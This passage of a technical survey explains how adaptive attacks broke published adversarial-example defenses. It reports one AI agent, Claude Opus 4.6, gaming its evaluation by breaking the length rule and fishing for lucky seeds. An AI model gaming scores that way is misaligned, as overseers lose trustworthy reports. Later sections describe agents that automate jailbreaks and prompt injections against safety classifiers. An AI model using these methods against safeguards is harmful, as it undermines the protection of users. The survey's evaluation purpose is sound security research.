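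According to Athalye and colleagues, the penalty failed because the set of nearest neighbors changes as the image moves. The gradient is computed from the current neighbors, so it may point in the wrong direction once others take their place. They therefore ignored the detector and attacked the classifier alone, requiring a large margin of confidence in the wrong answer. The detector accepted 97% of the resulting images as normal, compared with 98% of untouched test images.

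As with two of the ten earlier detectors, a stronger static attack would have exposed the problem, while the adaptive attack that Ma and colleagues designed had hidden it. (The figures are also a little odd. The appendix to the study gives an accuracy of 2% at a limit of 0.015, but the main table gives 5% at 0.031, where the attacker has more freedom and should do at least as well.)

Ma and colleagues replied privately that they had not meant the measure as a defense, and Athalye and colleagues recorded this in a footnote. The reply is fair about what Ma and colleagues proposed, but they had still argued that the detector was hard to evade.

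### Stochastic gradients

A defense can also make random choices each time it classifies an image. The gradient then depends on choices the attacker cannot predict, so a step that helps against one set of choices may hurt against the next. Suppose the slope for a pixel is $+3$ half the time and $-1$ the other half. The average slope is $+1$, but an attacker who looks at only one set of choices moves the pixel the wrong way half the time.

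Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the average. If $t$ is a random transformation with distribution $T$, the attacker wants to change the expected output, and

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

The first equality holds because the expectation is a weighted average whose weights do not depend on $x$, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker estimates the right side at each step by drawing $k$ transformations and averaging the resulting gradients. To do this, the attacker needs to know only the probability of each transformation, not which one the defense will use.

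*NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, the code page by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes a defense that enlarges each image to a random size and pads it with a random border to 331 by 331 pixels. An image of size $r$ fits into that frame in $(331-r+1)^2$ positions. Athalye and colleagues considered sizes from 299 to 330, which give 12,528 combinations of size and position. Combined with adversarial training, the defense came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

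In their own strongest test, Xie and colleagues attacked a small fixed set of patterns at once, and the network still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They called an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible", but an attacker can estimate the average over all the patterns from a random sample at each step. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy with randomization alone to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

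Guo and colleagues proposed five transformations of the input, some of which combine randomness with steps that have no gradient. Image quilting, for instance, rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. The best transformation kept over 60% accuracy in their tests, and they thought it "particularly crucial" that the attacker could not see the random choices. Athalye and colleagues made the classifier output their chosen wrong class every time, using EOT against random cropping, BPDA against reduced color depth and JPEG compression, and both together against quilting and the remaining transformation.

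Guo and colleagues said that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how the quilting worked. That may be true, but it applies to a different threat model.

### The mistake in the attack on activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning switches off random neurons in each layer of a trained network. Its designers, Dhillon and colleagues, had tested it with a one-step attack that used a single draw of the randomness. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and reported 0% accuracy. Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that this result was wrong because Carlini had made a mistake when he rebuilt the defense.

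The defense draws neurons from a layer $r$ times, with replacement, and keeps every neuron it has drawn at least once. The chance of drawing a neuron is its share $p$ of the layer's total activity, so the neuron survives with probability

$$q=1-(1-p)^{r}.$$

The defense divides the output of each surviving neuron by $q$ to make up for the missing ones. Dhillon and colleagues had set $r$ to the number of neurons in the layer and averaged the network's answers over many runs. Carlini left out the averaging and had to double $r$ to match their reported accuracy of about 83% on unmodified images. In a layer of 100 equally active neurons, this would raise the chance that a neuron survives from 63% to 87%. His copy therefore had much less randomness than the original defense.

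The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct copy of the defense. Even after 10,000 steps, it reached the chosen wrong class less than half the time. Dhillon and Carlini then tested the defended network on adversarial examples made for the same network without the defense, and 70% succeeded. This result led them to a new attack, which runs the image through the full defense but computes the gradient as if no neurons were missing. It cut accuracy to 0.1%.

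So the original verdict was right, but for two years the published evidence did not support it. Dhillon and Carlini say nobody would have found the error unless both teams had released their code. They also warn that BPDA follows an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack less effective.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The remaining two defenses try to clean an image before classifying it. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, searches near the input for an image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture resembling a handwritten digit. The defense searches for the $z$ whose picture is closest to the input and gives the classifier that picture instead.

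Both searches take many steps, and each step adds another factor to the chain-rule product. Over 200 steps, factors of 0.9 would shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, while factors of 1.1 would multiply it by nearly 200 million. Such vanishing or exploding gradients don't give an attacker a useful direction.

Reparameterization avoids the search. Let $g$ be the cleaning step, and suppose the attacker can find a smooth function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves alone, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker then considers only images of the form $x=h(z)$, for which

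$$f(g(x))=f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z)).$$

With the cleaning step gone, the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to $z$. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice is $h=G$, the generator. If the generator can already produce a picture, a perfect search for the closest picture it can produce would return that picture unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues therefore looked for a $z$ whose picture was close to the original digit but fooled the classifier, and they found one every time. The average change was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense, so even a perfect search by the defense would have added only a little robustness.

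Reparameterization defeated an idealized version of Defense-GAN but failed on the real one. The real defense's search is imperfect and usually ends at a slightly different picture, which was enough to undo the attack. BPDA worked better but succeeded only 45% of the time, which accounts for the 55% in the table. The attack on PixelDefend also used BPDA, and it lowered accuracy to 9% from the 46% that Song and colleagues had claimed. They had dismissed such an attack because of the vanishing gradients and the computation they required.

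Carlini presented Defense-GAN as an open challenge in his talk on the study. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues broke the defense in a 2019 revision of their 2017 paper, *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They searched among the generator's pictures, as in the attack on the idealized version, but added random noise to each candidate and averaged over the noise with EOT. This produced a picture that still fooled the classifier when Defense-GAN's own search landed slightly off target. Accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with Samangouei and colleagues' recommended settings. For more than a year, Defense-GAN's imprecise search had made it look much stronger than it was.

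### Warning signs

When an attack fails, the attacker needs a way to tell whether the network is robust or the search for adversarial examples is broken. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest the search is broken.

| Result | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer attack can take the same first step and then improve on it |
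| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack |
| An attack with no limit on distance sometimes fails | The attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Adversarial examples exist within the limit, so the gradient attack should have found them |
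| A larger limit on distance does not raise the success rate | The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one did, and more |

Most of these compare an attacker with more freedom or information to one with less. The first attacker can always copy the second, so its best possible attack is at least as good. If the second does better in the measured results, the first one's attack has missed adversarial examples that exist, and the test has overstated the defense's robustness.

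Several of the original papers reported results that could have made a careful reader suspect the defense without writing a new attack. Buckman and colleagues reported that adversarial examples made on another network lowered their model's accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. Samangouei and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on Defense-GAN with no limit on how much it could change an image, and it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time. The attack that Ma and colleagues designed against their own detector also had no limit, and it never succeeded.

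The signs are more useful for detecting spoiled gradients than for ruling them out. Every defense with spoiled gradients that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one sign, but they did not claim that the list was complete. Of the papers they studied, they singled out the one by Madry and colleagues for having checked for all the signs.

### The definition of an adaptive attack

The earlier definition of an adaptive attack comes from Athalye and colleagues, who required the attacker to construct it "after a defense has been completely specified" and to use knowledge of the defense. If the designers change the defense in response, the old attack no longer counts, and someone has to design a new one. Their paper compares a final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which researchers set aside until they have finished building a model.

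The attack that Buckman and colleagues wrote for thermometer encoding was arguably adaptive by this definition, and so was the one that Ma and colleagues tried on their own detector. Both were too weak, which the definition allows because it covers only what an attacker may know and do, not how skilled the attacker is.

Partly for this reason, they recommended running several attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, where $a(x)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces from $x$, the number to report is the one on the left:

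$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}.$$

Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30 out of 100 images, with no overlap. Reporting only the best single attack would give 70% robust accuracy. But a real attacker can choose a different attack for each image, which lowers robust accuracy to 40%.

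"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" objects to threat models that artificially limit the attacker's computing power, for example to fewer than several thousand steps. It counts two defenses as equally robust if they fail equally often, even if breaking one takes a second per image and breaking the other takes ten.

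## Thirteen defenses that their authors had tested adaptively, 2020

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defense also tried to break it with an attack designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this practice had made defenses robust. They attacked thirteen and broke all of them, using only techniques already in the literature. The designers' own adaptive tests had made the defenses look much stronger than they were.

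### Selection and results

All thirteen defenses had passed peer review at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that each illustrated some idea clearly, and took only one when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. They published their results for every defense they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that withstood attack. But they did not select the defenses at random, so we can't infer from thirteen breaks out of thirteen what share of all published defenses would have been broken.

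They contacted the designers before publishing. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other team never answered.

At least three of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive test, so the designers' record was a little worse than "nearly everyone" suggests. Some of the breaks were only partial. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that accuracy fell well below the reported figure, not necessarily to zero. The table covers eight defenses with results given as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

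| Defense | What it does | Accuracy under earlier attacks (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 50 | 0.16 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24 | Under 0.5 |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a yes-or-no question | 57 | Under 5 |
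| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48 | 0 |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images | 57 | 44 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50 | 32 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Gives each class its own detector | 55 | 37 |

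The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 8 steps out of 255, with two exceptions. The limit was about a third of that for ensemble diversity and about three times that for the earlier EMPIR figure.

The last three defenses in the table kept a good deal of accuracy, but it came from adversarial training. The network behind Mixup inference reached 42.5% accuracy without any blending. ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training were both less accurate than ordinary adversarial training alone.

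### A defense that breaks gradients on purpose

Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to make gradients useless. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that this kind of protection is a basic flaw, so a robust defense of this type would have been a surprise. It replaces the usual activation function, which decides what each neuron passes on, with

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

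Here $\mathbf{y}$ holds the outputs of a whole layer. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a tenth of the neurons in each layer "win" and the rest output zero. A tiny change to the image can change which neurons win, which makes the network's scores jump. Between jumps, the scores stay roughly constant. Changing the input by 0.1% can cause several jumps, so a gradient describes the scores only on a very small plateau around the current image.

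Xiao and colleagues ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them from new starting points. They also made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and transferred them, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed. Two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if their training starts from different random values, and transferred examples usually succeed less than half the time, so such a test can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

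Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack found some adversarial examples, apparently by luck. They decided that the attack needed the slope over a wider area, which can show the overall trend in the loss when the slope at a single point does not. They estimated it from 20,000 random perturbations of the image at every step. With 100 such steps, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained network and from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary one.

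(The description of this attack is slightly inconsistent. The text proposes finite differences, which compare the loss at different points, but the formula averages gradients at those points. On a perfectly flat staircase, the averaged gradients would still be zero.)

In the 2018 study, adversarial training alone had kept 47% accuracy on the same dataset and with the same limit. Adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of that protection. As with thermometer encoding, training against a weak attack had left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

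### A detector of unusual scores

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth and colleagues proposed to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and watching the logits. Suppose the network assigns the image $x$ to class $y$. For every other class $i$, the detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]+\big(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big),$$

where $z$ gives the logits and $\delta$ is the noise. The second term is the lead of class $y$ over class $i$ on the image itself. The first is the average lead under noise with its sign reversed. The sum is therefore the amount of its lead that class $y$ loses to noise, and the detector rejects the image if this amount is too large for any $i$.

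The following invented numbers show why the standard attacks are easy to catch.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner example | 0.5 | -4 | 4.5 |
| PGD example | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it stops just past the boundary between two classes, and noise easily pushes the image back. PGD keeps increasing the loss and ends with an abnormally large lead for the wrong class, which noise can shrink by more.

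Roth and colleagues anticipated that an attacker might try to account for the noise, so they combined PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method that had broken randomized defenses in 2018. This attack did only somewhat better than PGD alone, and they claimed a detection rate of 71.4% against it. EOT had made the wrong answer more stable under noise, but PGD still made that answer's lead far larger than it would be on a natural input.

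Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adversarial example would have to match natural images in both confidence and stability. They took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched near the original for an $x'$ that minimized

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This gives the altered image nearly the same logits as a natural image of the wrong class. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images when it used one type of noise, or 10% when it used ten. (With ten types, the detector needs a looser threshold for each to avoid too many false alarms.) They then used EOT to average the logit-matching objective over the noise. The detector caught none of the resulting images, so robust accuracy was 0%.

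Roth and colleagues had therefore chosen a suitable way to handle randomness but applied it to the wrong objective. Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack in 2019. Neither result establishes how well the detector would work with an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to match.

### Losses that favor failed attacks

Asymmetrical adversarial training, designed by Yin and colleagues, looked better than most of the thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defense to withstand attack.

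The defense has a separate detector $h_i$ for each class, trained to give high scores to images of that class and low scores to altered images of other classes. In one version, the defense chooses the class with the highest score and rejects the image if even that score is too low. To attack an image of class $y$, Yin and colleagues maximized

$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\ne y}h_i(x').$$

Suppose the original image shows a cat, and the attacker can reach two altered images. The first scores 9 for "cat" and 8 for "dog". The second scores 4 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", which is enough to avoid rejection. The loss is 8 for the first and 5 for the second, so the attack selects the first, which the defense still labels a cat, over the second, which the defense would have labeled a dog.

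Tramèr and colleagues call a loss like this inconsistent, because a higher value does not always mean a stronger attack. Even a perfect optimizer would return the first image, and the attack would fail. Unlike obfuscated gradients, which disrupt the search, an inconsistent loss can lead a perfect search to the wrong image, so more steps or better gradients won't help.

Their replacement picks a target class $t$ and first increases

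$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x').$$

With "dog" as the target, this is -1 for the first image and +1 for the second, as it should be. Once the target leads by a small margin, the attack raises only the target's score, so that the defense will not reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack with each wrong class as the target and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

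In the other version of the defense, an ordinary classifier picks the class, and only the detector for that class checks the image. Yin and colleagues had used part of the allowed change to fool detectors that play no role in the decision. A loss aimed at the relevant detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which was one reason Tramèr and colleagues thought their figures were close to the true robust accuracy.

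An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, which one very confident network can dominate. They knew this loss was inconsistent but tried it before writing anything more complicated, and it reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

### The other recurring themes

Consistency was one of six themes that Tramèr and colleagues found across the thirteen attacks. They also recommended attacking the whole defense whenever possible. Bafna and colleagues had compressed images with a Fourier transform before classifying them. They made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that compression undid them, much as blurring had undone weak attacks in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in their gradient calculation and needed to change a median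 of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, about the same as for an undefended network. Bafna and colleagues had claimed over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed. That should have looked suspicious, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make a person read a different digit.

If a defense has many parts, it may be easier to attack only the ones that matter. Li and colleagues' generative classifier used three networks and combined four terms into a score for each class. Only one of those terms varied much between classes, and PGD aimed at that term cut the classifier's accuracy below 5%. The classifier's randomness also made it misclassify untouched images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it made a mistake.

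Another theme is choosing an objective that makes the search easier, such as matching the logits of a natural image. Pang and colleagues' network, trained with their Max-Mahalanobis loss, assigns an image to the class whose fixed point is nearest to the image's features. Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved the features toward another class's point, and accuracy fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

Attackers also need to run the search properly. Pang and colleagues tested ensemble diversity with several similar attacks of only 10 steps each. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, starting from a badly distorted image and working back toward the original, eventually brought it to zero. These changes depended little on how the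 defense worked, so a competent static attack would have exposed most of the problem.

The sixth theme is to use a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training, as the failure of k-Winners-Take-All shows. Tramèr and colleagues put simplicity above all six themes, because a simple attack is easier to repair when it fails.

Hu and colleagues had tested their detector with a loss made of four terms. The detector accepts an image only if noise barely affects the network's answer and a few attack steps can change that answer. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the network was very confident about and blended it with the original image. They used binary search to find a mixture that passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without the detector flagging anything.

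### Old adaptive attacks on new defenses

Many designers had tested their defenses with attacks that broke earlier ones, making little or no change to them. An attack that was adaptive against the defense it was written for is static when reused this way. It may still work, but its past success is not evidence that it suits the new defense.

Yang and colleagues knew that similar defenses had failed in 2018, so they tested ME-Net with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), one of the methods that had broken them. BPDA gets around the reconstruction step, which has no convenient gradient, but it doesn't account for ME-Net's random deletion of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the attack and then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. Accuracy fell from 35% to 15% without adversarial training and from 50% to 32% with it.

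Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch" rule that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. *The Odds are Odd* comes close to this for PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, since it detects the abnormal scores those attacks produce. Tramèr and colleagues recommend using existing attacks only to check for obvious problems and basing the main evaluation on attacks written for the defense.

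Writing a new attack didn't guarantee a reliable test either. Yang and colleagues (a different team) proposed a defense for speech recognition that checks whether the transcript of the first part of a recording agrees with the transcript of the whole. They devised almost exactly the attack that Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. When Tramèr and colleagues implemented the same idea, it worked every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended system. They suspected a mistake in the original attack code but couldn't check because Yang's team had not released it.

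### Can a program design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that no tool could fully evaluate a defense. They pointed to AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks released the same year. Its inventors had tried it on four of the same defenses, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. AutoAttack also could not be applied directly to detectors.

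This is good evidence that a fixed set of attacks is not enough, but it does not rule out a program that examines a defense and adapts its attack to it. The no-free-lunch rule doesn't either. Someone could presumably build a weak defense that fools such a program, but they could also build one that fools a particular human expert.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks. They sorted the components of existing attacks into attack algorithms, loss functions and ways to make a network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it. Their program first looks for a version of the defended network that is easier to attack. It then tries combinations of algorithms, settings and losses on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample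 and repeats. After choosing one attack, it searches for another that works on the images the first failed on. It always checks the results against the unmodified defense.

Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defenses. On 10 of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so these results don't show how the program compares with experts, who had invented all the pieces it used. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that they had automated only part of the process and considered truly new attacks out of reach for automatic methods.

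Language models can read a defense's code and write new programs, so they are not limited to combining pieces from a list. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 that Carlini and Alex Kurakin had rewritten as clean exercises for a Google self-study course. An agent had to produce altered versions of 1,000 images, and it counted as breaking a defense if accuracy fell below half its normal level. In the paper's conference version, a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4, the best single model reported in the abstract, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations.

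The exercises are also based on real defenses, so messy code probably explains much of the gap. In an earlier round of tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. Another problem was closer to the one Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The best agent in that round got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form, made 22 of them usable for gradient attacks, and broke 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

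By 2026, agents were also improving the attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. The methods use a model's gradients to search for a short string of text that makes the model give a chosen answer. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 dangerous requests that the agents had not seen, their best method got past the model 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

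The agents' best methods also succeeded in all 50 prompt injection tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method had an 82% success rate, even after automatic tuning. But the agents had developed their methods on three unrelated models, using random text as the target, so the methods were not designed for SecAlign. They were stronger general attacks, like the Carlini-Wagner attack on distilled networks. The result against the OpenAI model is better evidence for automatic adaptation.

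The agents mostly combined and tuned known methods, and they did much worse when they had to start with only one method. They also sometimes cheated. In one run, after Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements, it used a longer string than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting values. This raised its training score without improving its results on new targets. Using a longer string in a test of a defense would have broken the threat model, so someone still has to check what an automated attacker has done.

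*Claudini* recommends such agents as the minimum test for any new defense. That seems reasonable, because a successful attack counts against a defense whoever wrote it. A failed attack is ambiguous, as it is with a human attacker, so it remains true that no tool can evaluate a defense comprehensively. But the broader claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is now too strong. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a similar system for jailbreaks, in which an agent rewrites an attack program and keeps or undoes each change according to the resulting score. Unlike a fixed attack, the agent can use detailed feedback about which techniques failed on which models.

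Human attackers may matter more for language models than they did for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that simple algorithms such as PGD broke image defenses far more effectively than people could, whereas the best attacks in ordinary computer security usually depend on human ingenuity. For language models, the paper recommends including human attackers in any comprehensive test.

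## Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, two defenses that held

Several of the defenses that researchers broke in 2018 and 2020 kept some accuracy, most of which came from adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks now keep over 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard tests. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies of it, and a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy against any attack within its threat model. Both results are consistent with the adaptive-adversary assumption, under which accuracy should fall when the designers' test was weaker than the attacks their threat model allows. These two defenses leave less room for such a weak test.

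### Training against the current attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the order of moves into the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss is low enough, no permitted change can cause an error, including changes from attacks not yet invented.

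Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale. For each batch of training images, they started PGD from a random point within that limit, took seven steps of size 2, and then adjusted the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images. They then ran PGD against the updated network for the next batch.

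Adjusting the parameters on the attacked image is justified by a result called Danskin's theorem. If $\delta^*$ is the change that maximizes the loss, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\max_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)=\nabla_\theta\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big),$$

so the defender can treat $\delta^*$ as fixed while computing the gradient. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues had neither, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

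The weak point of adversarial training is that PGD may miss the worst altered image, in which case the network could look robust in training and fail later. To check this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image they tested. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the losses were almost the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that a few isolated, much worse images might exist. The claim that adversarial training defends against every attack in the threat model therefore has only experimental support.

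Adversarial training also needs a large network. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify unmodified images with ordinary training.

### Weak attacks and saved attacks

The training loop takes less compute when it uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step instead of several. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks, to compare FGSM training with a modified one-step method on CIFAR-10.

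| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Robust accuracy, plain FGSM training (%) | Robust accuracy, modified one-step training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.72 | 76.14 |
| 4 | 61.58 | 62.12 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 42.43 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 25.89 |

Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure in 2017 and explained it. Within a small limit, the loss is nearly linear, so one step finds an image almost as damaging as the worst one. With a larger limit, one step produces only a narrow range of images, and the network can learn to handle those while remaining vulnerable to everything else. Accuracy on clean images does not reveal this failure. At a limit of 8, the network with no robustness classified 84.89% of them correctly, compared with 79.81% for the network that kept some robustness.

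FGSM training computes a new attack for each version of the network, but that isn't enough if the attack is weak. Training on a strong attack isn't enough either if the images come from another network. In cascade adversarial training, one of the nine defenses from 2018, the designers ran a many-step attack on a first network, saved the images, and trained a second network on them together with one-step attacks. The second network was far less robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training at the same perturbation limit.

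Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 86.0% of images made to fool an ordinary network, compared with 87.3% of clean images. This small gap helps explain why saved attacks become less useful. Once a network has learned to resist them, further training on them adds little. The same problem recurs with language models trained on fixed sets of attacks.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

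The original results look like those of a sound test. Accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, from 56.1% under a one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Black-box attacks were less effective than white-box ones, and PGD images made on a separately trained copy left accuracy at 64.2%. Mądry and colleagues also released their code and invited others to attack their networks.

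Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack in 2018, slightly higher than the designers' own lowest figure. Later figures come from larger networks that Carmon, Wang, Peng and their colleagues trained on more data, followed by those of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In all of these tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most about 8 steps out of 255.

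| Year | Network or study | Test | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 20-step PGD | 45.8 |
| 2018 | Re-evaluation by Athalye and colleagues | Many-step gradient attacks | 47 |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | AutoAttack | 59.53 |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 70.69 |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | AutoAttack | 71.07 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | AutoAttack | 73.71 |

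The tests became harder over the same period, so the table, if anything, understates the progress. How much the harder tests lower the measured accuracy depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues put accuracy under AutoAttack about one point below accuracy under a good 40-step PGD attack. For the modified one-step training above, accuracy fell almost nine points, from 51.31% under 50-step PGD to 42.43% under AutoAttack. The original 45.8% would probably be a little lower under AutoAttack too.

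In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still ranks first, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds a step to the same network that flattens small variations in its inner-layer outputs. This appeared to raise robust accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack. But accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the extra step, under a version of PGD combined with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the 2018 method for getting around steps with no useful slope.

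The same happened on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. MeanSparse's robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the network it was added to. In both cases, the adaptive attack erased the gain attributed to MeanSparse but left the robustness that came from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the old CIFAR-10 figure of 75.28% as the best result.

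### The guarantee behind randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, from its answers to noisy images:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

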